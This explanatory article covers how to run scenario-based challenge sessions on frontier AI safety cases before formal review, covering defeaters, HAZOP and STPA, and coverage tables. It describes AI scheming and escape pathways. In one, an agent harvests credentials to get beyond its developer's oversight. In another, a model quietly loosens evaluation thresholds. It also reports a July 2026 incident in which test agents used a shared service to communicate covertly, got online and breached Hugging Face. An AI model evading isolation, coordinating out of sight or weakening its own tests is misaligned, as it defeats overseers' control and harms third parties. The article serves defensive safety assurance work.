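# Scenario-based challenge sessions for AI safety cases before formal review

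## What a safety case is and why it is challenged before formal review

A safety case is a written, step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and military software, and AI companies and governments have begun to adapt them to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The developer usually prepares the case ahead of a major decision, such as whether to release a model. In the formal review, a reviewer inside or outside the company assesses the case to inform that decision. A challenge session takes place before the formal review. People who did not write the case test its argument against concrete scenarios, each with a starting state, a trigger and a course of events, and record where the argument fails.

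### What goes into a safety case

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) borrows its definition of a safety case from a Ministry of Defence standard, under which the case has to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" for a given application in a given environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) refers to systems that are "acceptably safe" to deploy. No developer can show that the risk is zero, so developers have to say how much risk they would accept. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives an illustrative threshold, at which risk becomes unacceptable if there is a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more.

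That threshold is the objective of the sketched case. Buhl and colleagues add three other components: the scope within which the case holds, the arguments that the developer has met the objective, and the evidence for those arguments. The scope in their sketch covers a model that anyone with a free online account can use, and it includes a buffer for expected improvements in capability. Once the model's capabilities exceed the buffer, the developer has to write a new case. The developer bears the burden of proof throughout, since reviewers presume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

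Safety cases spread after a series of industrial accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Critics of the older approach argued that complying with fixed design rules did not push companies to examine the safety of their systems comprehensively. Critics of safety cases object that a good one is very hard to write and hard to review, so a weak one can give false assurance. Buhl and colleagues concede there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

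At the head of the argument stands the top-level claim, the single statement about safety that the whole case has to establish. Authors often lay out the rest in a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), which produces a tree: claims, the reasoning that links them, and the evidence at the bottom. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, work through a hypothetical case whose top-level claim is that deploying a model "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". One small branch of it, slightly reworded, runs as follows:

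- The developer needs at most 7 days to detect a new type of cyberattack and take the model offline.
  - Incident monitoring detects every new type of attack within 1 day.
  - The developer revises the safety case in the time available (at most 5 days, if the total is to hold).
  - The developer takes the model offline within 1 day of the top-level claim becoming false. Evidence: a successful test of the emergency protocol.

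The larger case is an inability argument, a claim that the system lacks the capability to cause the harm in question. Nobody can test a model for types of attack that do not exist yet, so for these the case relies on a quick response after release. A neighbouring branch contains the further claim that no new AI-enabled attack would do more than $1 billion of damage in seven days.

Even in this small tree, the three lower claims entail the one above them only if the three activities follow one another without delay. Barrett and colleagues call this extra condition a side-claim. Writing it down lets a reader question it, for example by pointing out that the monitoring team might take a weekend to reach the people who can revise the case.

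A doubt of this kind becomes a defeater once someone records it against a particular part of the case. A defeater can target a claim, the evidence for it, or the inference from the evidence to the claim. A record of an attack that went unnoticed for a month would rebut the claim about monitoring. Sloppy logging during the shutdown test would undermine the evidence. Someone could undercut the inference by accepting that the test went well but denying that it supports the claim, because managers in a drill do not face the cost of switching off a product that earns money. Barrett and colleagues attach defeaters to both the monitoring evidence and the shutdown test. They think the doubt about monitoring is quite likely to stand, since attackers work to stay hidden and sometimes exploit a vulnerability for a long time before anyone notices.

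### How one doubt travels up the tree

The treatment of defeaters comes from Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method for building and testing safety cases. Its users first build a positive case, in which each step should follow deductively from the claims below it. They then search for defeaters and try to answer them. Any defeater they cannot answer becomes a residual doubt, and somebody has to assess and knowingly accept its risk. In *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) require the finished argument to be strong enough that no credible new information would change the judgement.

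They also separate exact defeaters, which assert that a claim is false, from exploratory ones, which raise a doubt to investigate. If an exact defeater stands, the claim counts as false. If an exploratory one stands, or if the investigation settles nothing, the claim and every claim above it count as unsupported. In the example, a standing doubt about one-day detection removes the support for the seven-day limit, then for the claim that new types of attack pose no risk, then for the top-level claim. One-day detection is therefore a load-bearing claim, as is every claim in a tree where each claim needs all of its sub-claims.

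The arithmetic points the same way. For illustration, Barrett and colleagues assign probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 to the three lower claims. If the claims are independent and every side-claim is certain, the probability that all three hold is

0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.43.

A more cautious method adds up the doubts, and it gives a lower bound even when the claims are not independent:

1 − (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.3.

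To reach 95% confidence overall, a fragment with just seven components needs about 99.3% confidence in each, and a real case has many more components. Bloomfield and Rushby put little weight on the absolute values and use them mainly to compare versions of an argument or decide where more work would help. Still, the calculation shows why a reader who finds each step fairly convincing may have little reason to believe the conclusion.

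### Why authors miss flaws in their own case

Barrett and colleagues doubt that the people who write a safety case will find most of its defeaters, even though they know the system best, because they regard writing a safety case as motivated reasoning. Psychologists distinguish reasoning that aims at an accurate judgement from reasoning that aims at a particular judgement. A developer who writes a case for its own model has a conclusion to reach, and the worry is that the team will try to demonstrate safety instead of finding out whether the model is safe.

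Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and interpret information in ways that fit an existing belief, can enter a safety case through ordinary technical choices. Suppose a team wants to show that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks and picks a proxy task to measure this. If the task is harder than a real attack, or badly suited to drawing out the skill, the model fails and the claim looks well supported. The team has not falsified anything, but it chose a poor test, and a reader who sees only the results would not notice.

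Groupthink makes such choices harder to question from within, because members of a close team tend to converge on a shared view and stop testing it. To counter this, Barrett and colleagues' checklist calls for a team member with a standing role as challenger. In their example, the challenger points out how little evidence exists on new types of cyberattack, and the team substantially lowers its confidence in that branch. The checklist also covers reasoning errors that familiarity can hide. For example, a team may use "uplift", the extra help that a model gives an attacker, in a stricter sense near the top of the tree than in the claims below. It may also cite an evaluation whose designers assumed from the start that AI systems lack the ability being tested.

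### Who challenges the case, and when

Barrett and colleagues do not ask the authors to become impartial. They propose a division of labour, the dialectical method, in which the developer's team argues as strongly as it can for safety while other people try to find gaps. They compare it to a trial, where the defence lawyer and the prosecutor are both partial and the exchange between them is still a fairly reliable route to a verdict. Their practical version has four steps, numbered from zero:

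- Step 0: the organisation assembles a team with varied backgrounds to write the case. For a cyber case this means at least cybersecurity experts, safety engineers and specialists in frontier AI.
- Step 1: the team holds regular internal red-teaming sessions on its own argument and registers the weaknesses as defeaters. Its aids include checklists, automated searches with language models, and pre-mortems, in which the group assumes that the case has failed and asks for the most likely reason.
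- Step 2: the organisation appoints internal challengers, subject-matter experts who had no direct part in building the case, to look for defeaters that the team missed.
- Step 3: third parties do the same from outside. They may be evaluation organisations, government agencies or independent researchers.

After each of the last three steps the authors revise the case, and they register what they cannot readily fix as residual doubts.

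A scenario-based challenge session belongs at Steps 1 and 2. It combines the working session from Step 1 with the independent challengers from Step 2, and leaves the authors time to repair the case before outsiders judge it. The practice has no settled name or agreed protocol. Barrett and colleagues say who should take part and which aids to use, but do not give a meeting agenda. In their checklist, they come close to using scenarios when they prompt authors to model insiders, organised criminals and persistent attackers with little skill. However, following a scenario through the tree claim by claim is a reconstruction from related methods.

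The argument that opposite biases correct each other relies heavily on a comparison with a trial, and the comparison is imperfect. A court has a judge and rules of evidence, and the defence does not choose the prosecutor. A company that appoints its own challengers can choose lenient ones, and even diligent challengers will share the authors' blind spots if they share their assumptions. AISI makes a related point about negative evidence in general, which is that a failed search for flaws is evidence only if there is good reason to think the searchers were capable and had the right incentives. It also expects safety cases to need searches for counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify the decision.

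The direct support is mostly testimony. Barrett and colleagues cite an external review of a missile defence system that uncovered a risk of inadvertent launch. One participant thought the reviewers found it partly because they lacked a strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe. Barrett and colleagues also cite a survey in which some experts warned that safety cases could become box-checking without thorough external evaluation. Both examples involve outside reviewers, so they support Step 3 more than the internal steps before it.

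### What the case faces afterwards

By late 2026, formal reviews of developers' safety arguments were new, and many were voluntary. Outside reviewers had begun to assess developers' risk reports, including Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind had put a safety case through external review. In the United States, President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme in June for the government to scrutinise frontier models before public release, as the law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires annual audits from 2028.

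On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement under which each is to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that the text does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. According to a Reuters report of 4 December, The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 and will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027. Under the accord, the auditor is to check whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. This is narrower than judging an argument that the system is safe enough, and a company could pass such an audit without having written a safety case.

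OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards for its actions. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

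Several senior managers would review each case, and any one of them could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, lists the reviewers as a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. It also says that the research managers in charge of a run would be held accountable for its safety case in their performance appraisals. This gives them a reason to take the case seriously, but a manager responsible for the run may also review the case, so the motivated reasoning that affects the authors could also affect the review. That would make challengers with no stake in the run more important.

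In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, OpenAI wrote that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review to advance from research to internal deployment and from there to external deployment. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, then proposed that companies across the industry demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to exceed a set limit on capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report of 1 December, notes that the proposal does not settle how the rule would be enforced or what role governments would play. For the first limit, OpenAI wants the criteria to focus on whether people can still monitor what the models do. A safety case for that limit would depend on a claim about monitoring, and in the cyberattack example a doubt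 about monitoring was enough to leave the top-level claim unsupported.

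## Building scenarios that test the claims

The cyber case described above includes the claim that monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day. If challengers ask "what if monitoring fails?", the authors can reply that the monitoring is good, and the challengers learn little. They learn more by describing a new type of attack that begins on a Friday evening, whose victim tells nobody until Tuesday. The authors then have to explain how the monitoring team would have heard of it within a day.

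### What a usable scenario contains

A scenario for a challenge session needs five parts. The list below is a reconstruction, modelled on how Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) wrote up possible routes to harm in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Their entries cover such things as where in the company's systems the AI starts, the stages it goes through and the capabilities it would need.

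- Starting state: which system is running, with what permissions, and which safeguards are on.
- Trigger: the event that sets things off.
- Course of events: what happens next, step by step, with times, and who knows what at each step.
- Claims touched: the claims in the tree that have to be true for the story to end well.
- Question to the authors: one question that they can answer with evidence, or by conceding a gap.

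One of the reviewers' own stories fits this form well. A safety researcher tests an AI agent in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, but gives it a powerful account and open internet access. During the test, the agent collects credentials and establishes itself outside the company, where the company can't oversee it. DeepMind's case relies on the claim that a misaligned model would need both great stealth and awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm. The reviewers judged that this route requires skill in cybersecurity and long-range planning, and that stealth and awareness are helpful but not necessary. A natural question for DeepMind is why a lack of stealth would rule out this route.

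Writers can leave out details that don't affect a scenario's outcome. In *Industrialising the challenge process*, a sponsored interview about risk scenarios in banking, Patrick Naim of the firm Elseware says a scenario is unlikely to be useful if changing its assumptions leaves the outcome the same. Naim has a product to promote, but his test is easy to try. If the one-day claim fails on a Friday but holds on a Tuesday, the day of the week matters and the authors should look at weekend staffing. If the result is the same on both days, the writer can leave the day out.

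*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, a post by AI Futures Project, which also published the AI 2027 forecast, argues for writing the story out in full. The post is about policy proposals, so using it for safety cases is an adaptation. It recommends repeatedly asking "what happens next?" Some proposals then turn out to be empty slogans, while others depend on a bad analogy or on somebody acting against their own interests for no apparent reason.

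"Humans oversee the model" can be a slogan of this kind. To write the scenario, the writer has to decide who reads which log, when, and what that person is authorised to stop. Writing events in order also exposes inconsistencies. When the group drafted a story in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development, it noticed that a robust agreement would need verification technology that did not exist yet, so it went back and added a programme to develop that technology. A timeline of the seven-day shutdown in the cyber case might show, for example, that the people who are supposed to revise the safety case are also busy handling the emergency.

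AI Futures Project asks proposers to write a plausible story in which their proposal works, and treats failure to do so as a serious warning. A challenge session could do the same by having the safety case's authors describe a success before the challengers change anything. The group acknowledges that readers cannot tell which details of a story matter, so a debate can get stuck on trivia, and that people tend to overrate the likelihood of events they have imagined in detail. Listing the claims each scenario touches helps with the first problem, and using several scenarios helps with the second. The group supports the method with examples it calls oversimplified and provides no measurements.

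### Where scenarios come from

The quickest source of scenarios is the pre-mortem. Barrett and colleagues word the question for safety cases as "If our safety case failed, what would be the most likely reason why?" A few people who know the case use it to list reasons. To turn a reason such as "we trusted the shutdown drill too much" into a scenario, someone still has to supply the starting state and the course of events. It helps if people write down their answers before discussing them. The DeepMind reviewers recommend this order for risk pathways and other judgements, because it keeps the first speaker from setting the agenda. Experiments have tested whether pre-mortems work, but the words "most likely" steer people towards failures they already have in mind. An entry in Barrett and colleagues' checklist helps counter this by having the team include at least one threat that nobody is discussing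 in the literature.

HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, is more systematic. Engineers in the process industries developed it in the 1970s, and it now has an international standard. According to *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022), a team divides the system into nodes, each with an operational function, and lists the attributes of each node. The team then combines every attribute with a set of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less", "part of" and "other than", to think of ways the system could depart from its design. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) uses HAZOP in safety arguments for machine-learning components and describes it as a brainstorming exercise for experts from several disciplines.

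For a challenge session, the input can be a single claim. Take one-day detection again, with monitoring as the node and incoming attack reports as the attribute. The guide words might produce these deviations:

- No: the victim hides the attack, so no report arrives.
- More: so many reports arrive that the team cannot read them within a day.
- Part of: large companies report attacks and small ones do not.
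- Other than: a report arrives, but an analyst files the attack under a known type.

Each deviation can serve as a scenario's trigger, but a case with 20 claims, three attributes per claim and seven guide words would give 420 combinations, most of them uninteresting. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (2016) warns of this combinatorial explosion and adds that the results depend greatly on the analyst's ability and on how the team works together. It therefore seems sensible to reserve guide words for the few claims that worry the challengers most.

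Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They decided against HAZOP for their own analysis because it assumes well-defined parts with a clear design intent and does not suit adversarial dynamics. The first point has less force here, since a claim in a safety case states what its authors intend. The second still applies, because a model that is working around its controls may cause several deviations at once, and a list that treats them one by one will not show the combination.

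Carlucci and colleagues chose methods designed for harm that arises from interactions. The most useful of these for writing scenarios is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which analysts study how people and machines control a process and how that control can become inadequate. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, sets out its four stages:

1. The analysts list the losses that stakeholders refuse to accept, and the hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss under worst-case conditions.
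2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives orders to whom and what feedback comes back. A controller may be a person, a team, a program or an AI agent.
3. They consider four ways in which each order could be unsafe: nobody gives it, somebody gives it when it causes a hazard, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts for the wrong duration.
4. They work out loss scenarios, which are the reasons why an unsafe order might occur.

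*From Silos to Systems* (2024) has a convenient format for the third stage. It describes an unsafe control action in five parts: the controller, the action, how the action goes wrong, the context and the resulting hazard. Analysts then develop this into a loss scenario by looking for problems such as missing feedback or a controller with an inaccurate model of the system.

Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to a generic AI company whose engineers use a coding agent. One hazard they identify is that the safeguards do not match what the model can do. One unsafe control action is that the safety team shuts down an instance of the model too late, after it has produced harmful outputs. They say this could happen because the company's decision procedure takes hours even though the team saw the need in time, or because the warning is in the system but waiting in a queue. To finish the scenario,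 challengers only have to say how long the delay lasts and whose approval the team is waiting for.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that a loss can occur even when every component in a control loop works properly. Carlucci and colleagues found more such cases with a related method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which traces how ordinary variation in people's work adds up. In one case, a company upgrades its coding agent overnight while the monitors remain calibrated to the old model. A safety case could have sound evidence for each safeguard and still not cover this change, because the evidence would date from before the upgrade.

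It is unclear how much STPA would add to a challenge session. Mylius suggests using it to check the coverage of a safety case, and cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, identified defects in the company's services. Doing the analysis up front "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That is encouraging, but the pilot was about service reliability, and it is easier to see in hindsight what an analysis would have prevented. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and did not confirm that their scenarios happen in practice. They also used language models to propose and group loss scenarios, and they caution that the results are candidates and that other analysts would plausibly arrive at a different set.

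### Pathways that weaken safeguards and pathways that cause harm

Scenario writers can also start from a map of the whole system and look for risk pathways, the routes by which it could cause harm. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues drew their own map because DeepMind had not published one. Its eleven components include the human reviewers, the model's memory, its tools, the monitors and the people who respond to incidents. They report that DeepMind's evaluations tested only one component, the language model. The team then brainstormed pathways and worked out four in detail.

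They divide pathways into two classes. In a precursor pathway, a model in use today weakens the company's safeguards, and a later model takes advantage of the gap. The weakening may be deliberate. For example, a misaligned model that helps maintain the evaluation software might loosen a scoring threshold by an amount small enough to pass review. Months later, the company tests a more capable model against the weakened standard. Precursor pathways can also arise with a well-behaved model, if staff hand over more and more work until they no longer understand what they are supposed to oversee.

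In a harm-materialisation pathway, a model causes severe harm directly. It may act on its own misaligned aims, or an employee may create the danger by mistake, as in the sandbox story. A precursor pathway can make this harm more likely by first weakening the safeguards that would have intervened.

This distinction affects where a scenario begins and ends. A precursor scenario may run for months and end without any visible damage, but leave a claim in some future safety case no longer true. Challengers who only write scenarios that end in disaster will tend to leave these out. The reviewers rated the deliberate version as low to moderate in plausibility, with a rising trend, and the gradual version as highly plausible without robust oversight. These ratings come from a team of six with little access to the developer, so they are more useful for deciding what to examine first than for estimating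 risk.

### A worked example: the July 2026 breach

Scenarios based on past incidents are hard to dismiss as far-fetched. A team can take the sequence of events from an incident report and replay it against its own claims. The DeepMind reviewers did something similar with software failures at CrowdStrike and Knight Capital. Incidents involving AI agents are now available too.

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal cybersecurity tests got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and then systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the weak point in general terms. The company had disabled internet access for many of the agents, but they could reach a shared internal service that was connected to the internet.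 The agents found ways to use this service to leave messages for one another and get online.

The first message dates from 12 May, and later that month an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. When the shared service broke down on 4 July, the leaders who handled the response did not know how significant these earlier observations were. Staff closed a known security hole, rebuilt the service and resumed the tests. The agents were online again by 8 July, and the security alert that led OpenAI to uncover their activity came on 19 July.

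Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised OpenAI's technical report as showing that the company had missed, and failed to act on, several such signs. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July. The account of what happened in May therefore rests largely on OpenAI's own investigation.

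Now suppose that another developer's safety case contains the claim "the test environment is isolated". The claim is invented for illustration and does not come from an OpenAI safety case. A scenario against it could read as follows:

- Starting state: many agents are taking a difficult cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards. They have no direct internet access, but they share an internal service that does. Some of the tasks may have no solution.
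- Trigger: an agent that is stuck on its task discovers that it can leave messages on the shared service.
- Course of events: other agents find the messages and one of them gets online. An employee notices something odd and tells colleagues, but the news does not reach the security team. Five weeks later the service fails. The security team repairs the faults it knows about and testing resumes. Within days the agents find another way out and enter another company's systems.
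- Claims touched: agents under test cannot reach the internet; they cannot communicate with one another; staff learn of a breach in time to act.
- Question to the authors: which services can the agents reach, what can those services reach in turn, and who has to approve a restart after a breach?

The authors might answer with a configuration record that proves internet access is off. The challengers can accept the record but deny that it supports the claim, because it covers only direct connections. That objection is a defeater against the inference. The authors could remove it by testing every service the agents can reach, or narrow the claim to "the test environment has no direct internet connection", which would leave a gap higher up in the tree.

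It is unclear whether a challenge session in the spring would have produced this scenario, which is easy to write with the report in hand. The DeepMind reviewers' sandbox story was written in April 2026, about three months before the breach, and has much in common with what happened. But in the story, the researcher had left internet access open, so a team that had switched it off could have replied that the story did not apply. Challengers would have needed to ask a further question, such as "What if the agent has no internet access of its own but can use something that does?" For the same reason, it is worth varying the finished scenario, for example with a single agent or a different shared service. Otherwise the authors may fix only the route used in the breach.

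### Choosing among scenarios

These methods produce far more scenarios than a session has time for. One way to choose is to set the scenarios against the load-bearing claims and see which of them nobody has tested. Coverage is then the share of load-bearing claims that at least one scenario touches:

coverage = load-bearing claims touched by at least one scenario ÷ all load-bearing claims.

The measure is a reconstruction, and the claims and numbers in this table are illustrative. Scenario A is the shared-service story. In B, approval for a shutdown comes too late. In C, an earlier model has loosened the test scoring. In D, a researcher leaves internet access open by mistake.

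| Load-bearing claim | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agents under test cannot reach the internet | × | | | × |
| 2. Agents under test cannot communicate with one another | × | | | |
| 3. Staff learn of a breach in time to act | × | × | | |
| 4. Staff can stop the tests at once | | × | | |
| 5. The tests measure the model's real ability | | | × | |
| 6. Outsiders cannot steal the model | | | | |

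The four scenarios cover five of the six claims, or about 83%. If there is time for only two, A and B cover 4/6 (67%), as do A and C, while A and D cover 3/6 (50%). Starting with A and then choosing whichever scenario adds the most new claims gives A, B and C, which reach the same 83% without D. The empty row matters more than these percentages, because it shows that somebody needs to write a scenario about theft.

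The coverage figure is more useful for finding gaps than for deciding when to stop. A scenario tests each claim it touches in only one set of circumstances, and a writer could reach 100% coverage with a single sprawling story in which everything goes wrong. Dropping D may also be a mistake, because D threatens claim 1 through human error, while A threatens it through a technical route. And the table can only contain claims that the authors thought to include.

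Ideally, the choice would also account for how likely and how severe each scenario is. Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank their hazards this way, arguing that estimates from public information would look more precise than they are. They leave the ranking to people inside a developer, who can consult incident histories and the volume of monitoring alerts. Internal challengers therefore have an advantage over outsiders if the developer lets them see these records.

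### Hazards that nobody imagined

A challenge session depends on somebody thinking of the right scenario. Critics can object that the most dangerous failures of a new technology will be those nobody has thought of, and that a session with impressive coverage will make people more confident without making the system safer. AI Futures Project acknowledges that the writer of a detailed story can similarly gain confidence while remaining confused about the parts the story glosses over.

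Barrett and colleagues run into the same difficulty in the cyber case, which relies on monitoring to catch new types of attack after release. The monitoring will also be open to doubt because it has to detect something unfamiliar, and assessing the risk from this residual doubt means estimating the harm from an unknown attack. They suggest putting more weight on resilience by arguing that the system and the people around it could cope with a surprise. In their checklist, developers also draw up an adaptive monitoring plan for unforeseen risks.

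Challengers can test much of that reply, because a scenario does not have to specify the cause. They can begin with "the model has done something harmful that nobody expected, and the first report arrives on the third day", then ask who reads the report and who can switch the model off. STPA suits such scenarios because a shutdown that comes too late is dangerous whatever made it necessary. The July breach is a reason to take them seriously, since the agents were online for days before the decisive alert, even though OpenAI had monitoring and an employee team had seen warning signs. If a developer relies on monitoring to deal with unknown hazards, its safety case depends on the claim that the monitoring works.

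Leaving the cause open helps much less with an inability argument, so the objection largely holds there. To test the claim that a model lacks the capability to cause a certain harm, challengers have to name a route to that harm before they can ask whether the model could follow it, and any route nobody has imagined stays untested.

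## Running a session step by step

Once the challengers have chosen their scenarios, the organiser has to collect a fixed version of the safety case, the decision it supports, a model of the system and its surroundings, and the period for which the case is valid. Published guidance supports collecting each of these, although it covers safety cases and their review in general.

### What has to be ready

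*Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from the Assurance Case Working Group of the SCSC, a British professional network for safety-critical systems, recommends putting a case under configuration control so that readers can tell the current version from obsolete ones. This matters in a session because every objection refers to a particular claim, and if the authors reword that claim, nobody can tell whether the objection still applies. It is sensible for the authors to freeze the case a week before the session and save their improvements for afterwards.

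The next step is to specify the decision that the safety case will inform. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for checking whether a decision-maker understands a safety case. The method can start only once there is an existing case, a named decision with an accountable decision-maker, and a statement of the decision's purpose, how critical it is and what a mistake would lead to. The reviewers in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* had no such statement, so they could not tell whether DeepMind had used its case to decide on deploying Gemini 2.5 or had written it as a research exercise. Without that statement, challengers don't know how much evidence to demand, since an argument that justifies more research may be far too weak to justify a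 release.

Without a published model of the system, the same reviewers could not tell what the case covered. DeepMind's top-level claim was about "AI model X", which might have meant the language model alone or the model with its tools, memory and guardrails. The case covered "internal deployment", which might have meant within DeepMind or across all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. A scenario can't be tested against a system described this vaguely, because the authors can answer almost any challenge by saying the system doesn't work that way. One page showing the components, what each can reach and who supervises them would rule out many such replies.

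DeepMind said its case would also hold for immediate successors of the model within four months, but it did not tie this limit to anything measurable. The reviewers pointed out that the company would spend those months improving abilities, such as planning, that could undermine the case. They wanted the case to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it. With that information, challengers can check whether a scenario falls within the period when the case holds and whether anyone would notice if that period had ended early.

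If one of the four items is missing, the organiser should consider postponing the session. The DeepMind reviewers wrote that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material before spending more time on it, and a company reviewing its own case has that contact.

### Who takes part

A session needs people in five roles. The author and decision-maker roles are based on the trial described below, the challenger role comes from the dialectical method, and the facilitator and recorder roles are inferred.

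- Authors: one or two people who know the evidence and can find it quickly. They can't be independent, and the session doesn't ask them to be.
- Challengers: three or four people who had no direct part in building the case. They should not report to anyone whose project depends on the verdict.
- Facilitator: someone who keeps the discussion on the claim in question and stops it when nobody is adding anything new. The facilitator may work for the same company but should have no stake in the result.
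- Recorder: someone who understands the notation well enough to attach an objection to the right part of the tree. An author would be a poor choice, because small changes in wording can make an objection easier to answer.
- Decision-maker: the person accountable for the decision. This person cannot be neutral about it, but should not have written the case.

The DeepMind reviewers recommend appointing their most experienced member as team leader. That person selects the team, sorts the first round of doubts and assigns work according to expertise, which covers part of the facilitator's job. The reviewers also found that challengers who knew more about AI, its evaluation and safety assurance identified concerns faster. They suggest that people new to safety cases practise on a small case that another team has already assessed, so they can compare results.

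Authors may become defensive in front of the decision-maker who will judge their work, and challengers may hold back if the decision-maker seems keen to go ahead. Having the decision-maker speak last would reduce this pressure but not remove it. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group suggests that people ask colleagues "Why am I wrong?" because "Am I right?" tends to draw answers only from those who agree. Asking "Why am I wrong?" would be a good way for a decision-maker or an author to open the meeting.

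### The order of work

1. Each challenger reads the case alone and writes down doubts.
2. The facilitator tells a scenario from start to finish, without interruption.
3. The group locates each claim in the tree that the scenario touches.
4. For each claim, the challengers say what would have to be true for it to hold in this scenario.
5. The authors answer from the evidence.
6. The recorder writes a defeater for whatever the answer leaves open, and reads it back to the person who raised it.

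Only the first step has a detailed precedent. The DeepMind reviewers each read the case individually before their structured analysis. Together, their first lists of doubts contained many of the concerns they developed over the next six weeks. When they returned to the lists at the end, they found several significant points nobody had pursued. For example, the case addressed whether the model was able to scheme but not whether it was inclined to, and it treated this ability as all or nothing. Participants should therefore keep their individual lists and return to them before the session ends.

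Steps 2 to 5 are a reconstruction. Step 4 is meant to make the authors' task more specific. If a challenger only asks whether a shutdown would work, the authors can describe the shutdown procedure in general terms. If the challenger says the shutdown has to reach every copy of the model within an hour, the authors have to produce a record of a test that did this or concede that they don't have one. They may also reply that an hour is too strict, in which case the group has found a disagreement about the claim itself.

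During the fifth step, the facilitator has to watch for uneven standards. The working group describes disconfirmation bias, the tendency to scrutinise unwelcome evidence and accept welcome evidence without much checking. An author may ask how many runs produced a bad test result but never ask this about a good one. Challengers can make the opposite mistake, so it is fair to ask the same questions about every result.

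### False claims and inadequate support

Some objections start as a feeling that something is off. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) treats such a doubt as a defeater that nobody has investigated yet, which can be worded as loosely as "I think there is something wrong here". Someone later investigates it and either dismisses it or turns it into a more specific objection. When time is short, the recorder can accept loose wording as long as the entry points to a particular part of the tree.

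Once the objection is clearer, the facilitator should ask whether the challenger thinks the claim is false or its support is inadequate. Someone who thinks the claim is false should be able to explain how the facts differ from it, while someone who thinks the support is inadequate may have no view on whether the claim is true. If a claim about the system turns out to be false, the company may have to change the system. If the support is inadequate, the system may still be safe, and the authors first need better evidence or a better argument.

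Bloomfield and colleagues explain that their software makes little use of what an open defeater asserts, because it is meant to show which parts of a case people are still contesting. The software also treats every step in the argument as sound until somebody attaches a defeater. Bloomfield and colleagues prefer this to ticking off good steps because a defeater records a reason.

When a session covers only part of a case, the default makes a step that survived an hour of questioning look the same in the tree as a step nobody discussed. The recorder can avoid this by keeping a separate list of the claims the group examined without finding an objection.

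### The RobotCorp trial

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried their method on RobotCorp, a fictional firm whose robots work alongside people in places such as car factories. Its chief executive wants to use a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write robot software faster. RobotCorp already has an adequate safety case for human-written code, so the researchers looked at the new risks from the agent. They focused mainly on scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues aims that conflict with the company's.

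Four people with backgrounds in safety engineering, decision strategy, autonomous vehicles and philosophy worked on the trial over twelve weeks, supported by a team leader and the developer of the method. They played two roles, the expert who writes the case and the decision-maker who relies on it. They began with DeepMind's case, found serious objections they could not remove, and limited the plan to RobotCorp's product developers. After studying the risk pathways, they brainstormed defeaters and revised the case. Their summary table lists 18 defeaters, one marked as superseded and the other 17 left open or unresolved.

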